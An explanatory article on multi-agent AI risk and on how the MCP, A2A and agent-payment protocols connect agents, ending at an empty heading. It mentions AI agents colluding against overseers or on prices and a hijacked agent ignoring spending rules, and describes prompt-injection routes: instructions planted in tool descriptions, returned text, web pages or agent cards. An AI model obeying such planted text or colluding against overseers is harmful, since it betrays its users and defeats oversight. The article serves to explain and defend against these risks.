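# Renewed attention to multi-agent risks as AI agents began to interact at scale, 2024–2026

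## Multi-agent risk and its history before 2025

Multi-agent risk is the risk that AI systems cause harm through their interactions, even if each behaves acceptably alone. Economists and computer scientists knew of versions of the problem long before chatbots existed. The risk drew renewed attention from late 2024, when companies began to connect AI agents to one another and to the same tools.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it reaches a goal or someone stops it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents are not always clearly distinct from ordinary software in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. An agent's principal is the person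 or organisation it acts for.

A software firm may have one agent write code while another tests it. The firm is the only principal, so it can read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch both agents off. In a multi-principal system, the agents answer to different people. When a shopper's agent negotiates with a shop's agent, neither side can normally read the other's instructions, and nobody has authority over both. Most deployments are still teams with a single principal. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes multi-principal systems as only beginning to emerge.

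### Two dilemmas

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the prisoner's dilemma is a standard example of sensible individuals reaching a bad joint result. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. The table gives the years in prison each suspect receives for each combination of choices.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
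|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 10, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 5 |

If B stays silent, confessing cuts A's sentence from one year to none. If B confesses, confessing cuts A's sentence from ten years to five. A therefore does better by confessing whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so two prisoners who are neither malicious nor stupid each serve five years, when they could have served one if both had stayed silent.

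Repeating the game can make silence the better choice. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* that the two suspects will face the same choice again, and that each stays silent until the other confesses, then confesses in every later round. A suspect who stays silent serves one year per round, an expected total of 1/(1−*p*). A suspect who betrays the other serves nothing now and five years in every later round, an expected total of 5*p*/(1−*p*). Silence gives the shorter expected sentence when *p* exceeds one in five. Repeated contact can thus sustain cooperation without any agreement, which is good for partners but can also let rival sellers keep prices high.

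An agent built on a language model may often interact with a near-copy of itself. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think such an agent should cooperate even in a single round, because its counterpart will probably make the same choice, and so one is unlikely to cooperate while the other defects. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. It remains contested, and it could also lead agents to cooperate in ways that outsiders would not welcome.

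The shared-resource dilemma, or tragedy of the commons, extends the trap to larger groups. Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each boat takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain, the lake refills, and the catch can continue indefinitely. If one boat takes 20 instead, only 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80, so the boats must together take 20 tonnes less than usual next season to restore the stock. Split equally, that is 4 tonnes each. The boat that took extra is still 6 tonnes ahead, while the other four have lost 16 between them. Every owner can do this calculation, and if all five take 20 tonnes, the lake is empty after one season.

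Both cases are social dilemmas: each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. For example, drivers can safely use either side of the road if they all choose the same one, but they may collide if they choose differently, even though none of them wants to crash. In the strict case, the agents share a single goal, like relay teammates who win or lose together, unlike rival runners who each want the same medal. Talking usually solves the problem, since one agent can announce a plan and the rest have no reason to deviate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, except where agents have no time to talk or cannot share what they know.

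Conflict here means any case in which agents with differing goals reach an outcome worse than one they could have agreed on. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and the depletion of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. This gives one diner more choice, but if every diner's assistant does it, the restaurants appear full and nobody can plan an evening.

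Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system. Two petrol stations collude if their owners agree by telephone to keep prices up. They may also keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, if each learns that the other will respond to any price cut with its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Explicit and tacit collusion are harder to tell apart in software, because programs may signal in ways people do not recognise and it is hard to ascribe intentions to them. Collusion is also a problem outside markets, because some methods for keeping AI safe use one model to check another and fail if the two cooperate against the person in charge.

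Greater capability is a less obvious solution to conflict and collusion than to miscoordination. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may act on those incentives more effectively.

### Multi-agent research before language models

Researchers have studied groups of artificial agents since the 1970s, at first under the name distributed AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) traces the shift from early programs that simulated collective behaviour to systems in the 1990s and 2000s that tackled practical problems such as auctions, disaster response and negotiation. *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gave the field a widely used definition of an agent as a system that operates without direct human control, responds to its surroundings, takes initiative towards goals and interacts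 with other agents.

Machine learning then focused on a narrower set of problems. Its best-known multi-agent successes came in chess, go, poker and StarCraft, mostly in two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are mathematically convenient because a player can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so a designer doesn't need to know whom the system will meet. No strategy offers that guarantee in coordination problems, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the result depends on what others choose.

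Dafoe and colleagues measured the field's tilt toward pure conflict by sorting citations with keywords, a rough proxy. Of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work, around 10–15% went to studies of purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. Yet if two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games contain some common interest. The field's best-known systems had few chances to learn about trust or promises.

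### The flash crash of 2010

The standard example of automated systems destabilising one another comes from financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed the episode from records of individual trades.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the official inquiry, describes the resulting loop, in which the initial selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

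High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, generated much of that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, so it did not reflect real demand. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

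The E-mini price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. But the damage had already spread to other securities, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

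Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower participants. In the later journal version of the paper, they report that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell and was roughly the same as on the three days before the crash. A test of one such program in a calm market would probably have found nothing wrong. The remedy that worked was an exchange rule, which required no repair to anyone's software.

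The analogy with AI agents has limits. Trading programs follow narrow rules in a market where an operator can halt all trading at once. Language-model agents are slower, but they act in many more settings, most of which have no equivalent of the five-second pause.

### The safety agendas of 2018 to 2020

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) brought such cases into AI safety. The paper starts from a familiar problem, that a system pursuing a measurable target may meet the target without achieving its purpose. It lists five ways in which several such systems can fail together: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, false or filtered inputs, and the hijacking of another system's goal.

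In accidental steering, several agents together cause a failure that none of them intends and none could cause alone. Suppose each agent *i* raises a shared quantity by *αᵢ*, which helps everyone until the total passes a threshold *a* and then does harm. The failure occurs when every *αᵢ* is smaller than *a* but their sum is larger, as when four agents each add 3 and the threshold is 10. Manheim wrote that failures among several agents were already occurring, largely unnoticed, and that safety researchers were not concentrating on them. Hammond and colleagues later judged Manheim's focus on targets pursued too far useful but too narrow to capture every multi-agent risk.

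Three agendas followed in 2020. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, dealt with how to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It drew on international relations and behavioural economics as well as computer science.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classified delegation to AI by the number of people and systems involved. One person may delegate to one system, one person to many systems, many people to one system, or many people to many systems. Most safety research dealt with one person and one system, but Critch and Krueger doubted that a powerful system would stay in a one-to-one arrangement for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators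 would also have reason to sell copies, and rivals would have reason to build their own systems.

It was less clear whether anyone needed to prepare for this in advance. Critch and Krueger cited two hopeful precedents, the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals and the informal cooperation that produced the internet's technical standards. They also cited two discouraging ones, the flash crash and the First World War, in which tactics lagged disastrously behind weapons. They declined to predict which kind of precedent would apply, but recommended technical preparation anyway.

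The agenda by Dafoe and colleagues distinguished the "vertical" problem of making an agent do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of getting agents to deal well with one another when their principals want different things. Later work returned to this distinction repeatedly. The horizontal problem calls for work on bargaining, credible promises and trust. It would remain even if the vertical problem were completely solved, because a perfectly loyal agent still serves only one side's interests.

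### Why researchers tested one model at a time

These warnings did little to change how laboratories tested their models. Hammond and colleagues wrote in a 2025 report that developers still built and tested AI systems in isolation. One reason they gave was that groups of advanced agents were rare, and those that existed often worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Another was that researchers had not yet solved the safety of a single system, a problem that becomes harder with more systems. While the report was in preparation, Lewis Hammond said in a talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that few groups of advanced agents had yet appeared. Testing models together is also difficult in practice, because a laboratory can examine its own model thoroughly but cannot know in advance which other agents that model will meet.

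From 2024, it became harder to dismiss multi-agent risks on the grounds that AI agents rarely interacted. Models became able to carry out tasks with many steps without a person prompting each one, so agents could run long enough to encounter others and react to them. A company could also run many copies of a model without training it again. Open standards then made agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets independent agents find one another and exchange tasks. Before such standards, a developer who wanted two companies' agents to work together generally had to build the link by hand.

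### Main events, 2024–2026

- **2024:** Piatti and colleagues publish GovSim, a simulated test of how language models manage shared resources.
- **November 2024:** Anthropic releases MCP.
- **February 2025:** The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes the report by Hammond and colleagues.
- **April 2025:** Google announces A2A.
- **August 2026:** Applications close for the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call with four other funders, which offers up to $1 million per project.

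## How MCP and Agent2Agent connect agents

MCP specifies the format and order of messages between an AI application and its tools, and A2A does the same for messages between agents. The line between a tool and an agent is somewhat blurred, but the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as having well-defined inputs and outputs and generally predictable behaviour, such as a calculator or a weather lookup. An agent can plan, hold a conversation and use tools of its own, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

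A hotel booking can involve both MCP and Agent2Agent. Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent for two nights in Lisbon in June at no more than €150 a night. The travel agent needs a tool to check the traveller's calendar, and it will get the room from a hotel chain's booking agent.

### Checking a calendar through MCP

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application the traveller uses, and it coordinates the language model. The server is a program that offers tools, in this case the calendar. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates a separate one for each server. The steps below follow an example in the Model Context Protocol documentation, but use a calendar instead of a weather service.

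1. The client requests a list of the calendar server's tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. One tool might find free dates and need a start date and an end date.
3. The host adds these entries to the tools from every other connected server and places the combined list in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes.
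4. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs 1 June and 30 June.
5. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the client to the calendar server, which runs the search.
6. The server returns the free dates, 12 to 14 June. The host adds them to the conversation, and the model carries on from there.

Under MCP, a model uses a service such as a calendar only through a server. The model chooses a tool based on the description that the server's owner wrote, then reads whatever text the server returns. An attacker can plant instructions in either the description or the returned text.

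MCP also limits the information each server receives. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only what it needs. The calendar provider would not learn the traveller's budget unless the model included it in a call.

The current Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but they do not require any particular way of asking for approval. An application that runs every call without confirmation can still conform to the standard.

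A server may label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, to help the host determine when to ask the user for confirmation. The host should treat an unlabeled tool as destructive. But the labels aren't guaranteed to be accurate. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged on its blog in March that a server could label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. According to the same post, many servers don't label their tools, and most applications treat a server as trusted once the user has chosen to install it.

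According to the post, a tool's risk also depends on which other tools are available in the same session, a point that applies well beyond tools. For example, a tool that searches email becomes dangerous when the session also includes a tool for reading web pages and another for sending messages, because a malicious page could induce the model to send private mail to a stranger. Inspecting the three tools separately would not reveal this risk.

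MCP became easier to run on a large scale in July 2026, when its maintainers made it stateless. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake and then maintained a session. According to McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), operators had to send each request in a session to the same machine or share session data among all their machines. Now every request contains the information a server needs to process it, so any available machine can respond. If a server must keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier to include in the next call.

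### Booking a room through A2A

Once the travel agent has the dates, it needs to find the hotel chain's booking agent. The chain publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed location on its website. The card gives the booking agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and the kind of login it requires. The travel agent can fetch the card from that location, or its developer can supply it in advance. A card may list several technical formats in order of preference, and the travel agent uses the first one it supports. Ghumare (2026) describes these details in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers.

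The travel agent then sends a message with the dates and the price limit. The booking agent can answer a simple question directly. For a longer job, it opens a task, which is a record with its own identifier, and reports progress using a fixed set of states.

| State of the task | What it could mean in this example |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The booking agent has the request but has not started. |
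| Working | The booking agent is searching for rooms. |
| Input required | The booking agent needs to know the traveller's arrival time. |
| Authorisation required | The booking agent needs approval before it reserves the room. |
| Completed | The booking agent has finished and returned its result. |
| Failed | The hotel's reservation system broke down. |
| Cancelled | The travel agent called off the job. |
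| Rejected | The booking agent declined the job. |

The travel agent can check the task's state repeatedly, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address to which the booking agent sends them. This lets a task continue for hours or days, while the agents exchange further messages if needed, for instance about whether the traveller would accept a room near the airport. The finished output is called an artifact, which here would be a confirmation with a reservation number.

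Approval can pass through several agents. For example, the travel agent may be working for a company's expenses agent. When the booking agent asks for authorisation, the travel agent can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare warns that passwords should be sent by a separate route, because every agent in the chain could read a password sent through it. Approval for one step also must not count as approval for later steps.

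The travel agent may also ask to cancel a task. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving agent to try, but does not guarantee success, because the task may already be finished or past the point where it can be stopped. This is a much weaker control than the exchange's trading halt in the 2010 flash crash, which stopped every participant at once. A cancellation request applies to only one task, and the agent that receives it may belong to someone else.

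### What the travel agent cannot know

A2A assumes that the other agent may be opaque, so the travel agent gets no access to the booking agent's model, instructions, memory or tools. The booking agent might use MCP to search the hotel's database, or delegate part of the job to a third agent, but the travel agent would see only the messages, the state of the task and the artifact. This makes commercial sense, because a hotel chain is unlikely to join a system that exposes its pricing software to every app that requests a room.

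The booking agent's goals therefore remain hidden. Without violating the protocol, the hotel chain could have instructed it to fill the least popular rooms first, or to find out the traveller's maximum price and quote just below it.

An agent's competence is also difficult to judge in advance. A card describes skills through names, tags and examples that have no standard meaning, so the travel agent's model has to infer whether "hotel booking" includes changes and refunds. Ghumare adds that A2A has no standard registry of agents. A developer who wants a vetted list must build or buy one. The "completed" state is only the booking agent's own report, so the travel agent needs another way to confirm that the room exists.

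A2A's main defence against dishonesty is the signed agent card. The hotel chain puts the card's contents into a standard order and signs them with a secret key. The travel agent checks the signature with the matching public key. If a fraudster copies the card and changes the address so that bookings go elsewhere, the check fails.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare makes the narrower claim that a signature protects the card's integrity, while the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. The narrower claim seems right, because a misleading card signed by a hotel chain will still pass the check.

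Such matters can arguably be left to safeguards outside the communication standard. Email and the web became useful without guaranteeing honest correspondents or honest shops, and people later added spam filters, customer reviews and consumer law. The agent protocols leave room for similar additions. But the safeguards for email and the web took years to develop, and many of them rely on a person noticing that something is wrong, which a user cannot do if an agent books a room while they are asleep.

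Failures may also be hard to reconstruct afterwards. A single request can pass from the travel agent to the booking agent and on to several MCP servers, and Ghumare notes that developers monitor each of these layers separately. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the flash crash from records of individual trades, but investigators of a failed chain of A2A tasks might have to collect logs from several companies, some of which would have reasons not to share them. Task identifiers would help investigators match any logs they obtained.

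### Growth from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had just founded within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports that MCP then had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, the code libraries that developers use to build with it.

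The Model Context Protocol project (2026) put downloads at close to half a billion a month when the stateless version came out on 28 July 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August and more than doubled in August alone, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

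Google launched A2A later, on 9 April 2025, with more than 50 partner companies, as Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) reported in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June, and a competing standard from IBM merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable release, followed in March 2026 and set exact rules for producing and checking signed cards. A month later the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP.

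That foundation has also grown quickly, from fewer than 40 members at launch to more than 250, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. Its members include direct competitors, which would have less reason to rely on a standard that one rival could change at will. The foundation governs the standards, while the agents' owners remain responsible for how the agents behave.

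### What the adoption figures measure

These figures show that developers have adopted both standards, but they don't measure how often agents with different owners interact. Download counts are especially imprecise because one company's automated systems may download the same library many times a day.

Tool calls are closer to actual use, but the ChatGPT figure is a ratio with no absolute count, and a large multiple is easier to reach if the January number was small. OpenAI was also expanding access to connected tools at the time. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that one request often produces several calls. When a user asks for help with a meeting, ChatGPT may search a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Those searches take at least four tool calls, all for the same user, and may involve no other agent.

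Conversely, some MCP tool calls may be contacts between agents that nobody records as such, because an MCP server could have an agent behind it. The A2A Project considers it conceivable that an agent would offer some of its simpler skills this way. The total number of calls does not show how common this is.

"Supporting organisation" is an even vaguer category. It could include both a company that runs thousands of A2A agents and one that only endorsed the standard. A week after the Linux Foundation announced more than 150 supporters, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number of supporting technology companies at over 100. The two may have counted different things. Sources differ even on a simple measure such as GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks on a code-hosting site. The Linux Foundation reported more than 22,000, while the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent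 (A2A)* project page shows 6,198.

Individual deployments offer somewhat better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can send messages and start calls through them. The two agents have different owners, but they are helping the same user make the same call, so they have far less room for conflict than a traveller who wants a cheap room and a hotel that wants to sell an expensive one.

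Almost all of these numbers come from organisations that created, host or sell products based on the standards. That doesn't make them false, but the sponsors choose which numbers to publish. For assessing multi-agent risk, it would be more useful to know how many A2A tasks are completed each month between agents with different owners, and what share end in a dispute. The sponsors' announcements don't include either figure.

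### Whether the launches caused the renewed concern

The dates do not support the simple claim that the protocols caused the revival of interest in multi-agent risk, although the two came at about the same time. Manheim's paper and the three research agendas appeared between 2018 and 2020, and Piatti and colleagues published their simulation of shared resources in 2024, before MCP had much effect.

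The main risk report, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, came out in February 2025, two months before Google announced A2A. MCP had existed for about three months, which left little time to plan and write a survey of a whole field. MCP was also not an obvious reason to write one, because Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a way to connect AI assistants to company data, business software and programming tools. Its stated purpose did not include communication between different owners' agents.

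It seems more likely that models' growing ability to carry out long tasks gave companies a reason to connect agents and researchers a reason to worry about the results. Google's account of A2A's origins fits this explanation, since some multi-agent systems predated the protocol. Surapaneni and colleagues wrote that they designed A2A to address problems Google had met while deploying large multi-agent systems for customers.

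The claim is much stronger for computer security, where all of the following work responds directly to the protocols. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a guide to MCP security that covers agent identity, delegation and the isolation of tools. Ghumare cites two security analyses of A2A. One, from the Cloud Security Alliance, ranks forged agent cards and weak proof of identity among the main threats. The other, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes cards that imitate a trusted agent and cards with hidden instructions for the model that reads them. By March 2026 MCP's developers had also received five proposals for new tool labels, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after they ran into gaps while using MCP in their own products.

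However, this work mostly concerns attackers who forge, hijack or deceive. The older research also covers what can happen without such attacks. For example, two hotel chains' booking agents could present valid signatures, follow A2A exactly and still learn to keep room prices high, and a security reviewer would find nothing to fix in the connection between them.

The protocols may still have helped the older concern spread by giving researchers a concrete system to point to and making large numbers of interacting agents easier to imagine. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing. There is good evidence that the launches prompted new work on security, but weak evidence that they did so for collusion and conflict.

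## How agents pay, and how much they buy

MCP and A2A let the travel agent find a room in Lisbon and agree on a booking, but neither specifies how the agent pays. Online card payments rest on the assumption that a human presses "buy", and PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* identifies this as the assumption that agents challenge.

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the bank cannot tell whether the customer wanted it, the agent misunderstood, or a malicious web page hijacked the agent. If the customer disputes the charge, it is unclear who should bear the loss. In an article on agent payments, Visa lists four candidates: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. Existing law was not written for delegation to software, and there may be no clear precedents yet.

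If the traveller gave the agent a card number, the agent could spend up to the card's limit at any shop, and any text it read could lead it to do so. From 2025, technology and payment companies published several schemes that give agents narrower permission to spend.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. AP2 relies on mandates, which are records of what the user authorised, signed in much the same way as A2A's agent cards.

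The first version had an intent mandate for the rules of the purchase, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate for the charge. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a buyer who wants a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The buyer would approve a maximum price, a size and a colour in advance.

Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open, setting limits, or closed, describing one specific purchase. A traveller at the screen approves the closed mandates directly, much as in an ordinary online purchase. If the traveller is asleep, the booking follows these steps from AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

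1. The travel agent drafts open mandates for two nights in Lisbon, 12 to 14 June, at no more than €150 a night. It adds its own public key, so that no other agent can use them, and ideally a short expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the traveller, who signs them. This is a screen that runs on ordinary, predictable code. AP2 bars language models from this role.
3. The agent finds a room. The hotel returns a signed checkout with the room, the dates and the price.
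4. The agent writes closed mandates for this booking and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the price or the dates.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the bank or digital wallet that holds the card. The provider checks the booking against the traveller's limits and returns a payment credential.
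6. The agent passes this credential and the checkout mandates to the hotel. The hotel's system checks the hash and the limits, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the credential covers this checkout.
7. The hotel and the processor issue signed receipts, whether they accepted or refused.

The checks must run in predictable code even if the hotel uses a language model to talk to customers, because AP2 treats every agent in the chain as a potential attacker. Yet the specification makes the shopping agent itself responsible for not using an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. A hijacked agent might ignore this rule and book two hotels. The credential provider could catch this if it saw both payments, but each hotel would see only its own booking.

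Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, where work on the core specification will continue.

### Other ways to pay

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, according to a timeline by Vorniceanu (2026). They designed it around shops' existing systems. Its first use was Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users pick an item, confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving the chat. Stripe replaced their card details with a token that a thief could not use elsewhere, and the shop handled delivery and returns. A person approved every purchase, so ACP did not at first need anything like an open mandate.

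Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify and large retailers such as Walmart and Target. UCP covers more of the purchase, including product catalogues, shopping carts, loyalty accounts and order updates after the sale. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes AP2 as a specialised payment layer that shops can add to UCP if they want agents to buy while the user is away. According to Forrester, a research firm, Gap's chief technology officer preferred UCP to ACP because it gave merchants more say over the shopping experience.

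The card networks kept their existing systems and added checks on the agents that use them. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce appeared a day apart in April 2025. Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification, then issues tokens tied to individual users. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, according to Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025). A directory of verified agents and merchants followed in June 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). As with A2A's signed Agent Cards, verification does not guarantee that an agent will behave well.

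x402 is for payments from one program to another, often for a single piece of data or a few seconds of computing. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers set aside in 1997 but that never came into routine use, because fixed card fees made tiny payments uneconomic. A program requests a resource, the server replies with the code and a price, and the program pays and repeats the request. Payment is usually in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, which now cost a fraction of a cent to transfer. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed x402, which went live in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched a similar system, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026.

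### What a mandate proves

Mandates are useful evidence in a dispute. If the traveller signed a limit of €150 a night and the hotel charged €180, the card network can compare the records and see who broke the terms. AP2 also allows verifiers to rely on approved agent providers. The evidence is weaker when the traveller's own signature is missing, because proof of consent then depends on trusting the provider.

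AP2's developers also present mandates as the answer to "hallucinated" purchases, in which a model buys something the user never asked for. That is convincing when the user sees the final basket, but less so when the user has approved only limits. The checks would stop a booking in Porto or a room at €200, but not a windowless room above a nightclub unless someone had thought to exclude it. The agent drafts the limits, and the specification does not cover how it works out what the user wants.

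A valid mandate also doesn't show how well the agent bargained. If the agent paid €149 for a room the hotel would have sold for €110, every signature would still be correct. The signatures would also be correct if hidden text on the hotel's page had led the agent to believe that no other rooms were left. A mandate wouldn't show tacit collusion between the hotels' booking agents either.

The payment schemes establish whether an agent had permission to buy, but not whether a market of authorized agents will produce fair prices or resist manipulation. Because agents can spend money, such failures can cause immediate losses, which made commerce a concern for AI safety as well as for payment engineers. Longer chains of agents are harder still, because the current version of AP2 does not cover the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

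### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

Instant Checkout was an early test of whether people wanted to buy inside a chatbot. In early March 2026, news reports suggested that OpenAI was scaling it back. OpenAI confirmed this on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), saying the initial version had not been flexible enough. Shops would use their own checkouts, and ACP would expand to help people find products.

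Few shops had ever used the feature. Press reports put the number of Shopify merchants using it at about a dozen, while Shopify put it closer to 30, out of millions on its platform, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

Etsy offered millions of items through Instant Checkout but did not see a large volume of sales. Walmart shoppers were about a third as likely to buy products sold inside the chat as products that required a click to its website. Walmart's Daniel Danker explained that customers feared ordering five items and receiving five boxes. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), which collected these accounts, also found that retailers wanted to keep control of the sale so they could offer loyalty rewards and suggest other products. Shoppers and retailers mostly preferred the checkout they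 already had, and none of their complaints was about agents misbehaving.

OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's "dots" agents can fill a basket, but the user must review the items, the total and the card, then approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. At launch, only American subscribers on the Pro plan could use Wallet. OpenAI expects users eventually to set spending limits and leave the purchases to the agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

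Some sellers refuse to sell to agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced plans that same week to block them from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

### Visa's shopping test

On 5 November 2026, Visa published a test of how well AI models shop. It gave 22 models from 12 laboratories three attempts at each of 15 tasks, such as choosing a television or a laptop. The customer did not state every requirement at first, so the model had to ask. In one task, the customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended but did not mention a budget or a need for gaming features. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing.

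Visa (2026) reported that the models passed 57.2% of runs. The best models passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reported that models from the Gemini and Muse families scored highest. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs on average, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

Models succeeded on all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, the figure would have been about 19%, so the failures were partly concentrated in weaker models or harder tasks. But models also often failed tasks they had previously passed.

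Of the failed runs, 54% (about 23% of all runs) still ended in a purchase. A model could also fail for asking too few questions, so some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck.

A mandate would do little to prevent these mistakes. An agent that never asks about gaming will draft a mandate that does not mention it, and a customer in a hurry may sign it. The test also left out much of what could go wrong in a real market. Visa has not yet extended it to checkout and payment, and in the published results no seller's agent bargains against the model helping the customer. Visa benefits from drawing attention to the problem because it sells services meant to make agent purchases more trustworthy, but the large differences between models are still informative.

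### How much agents buy

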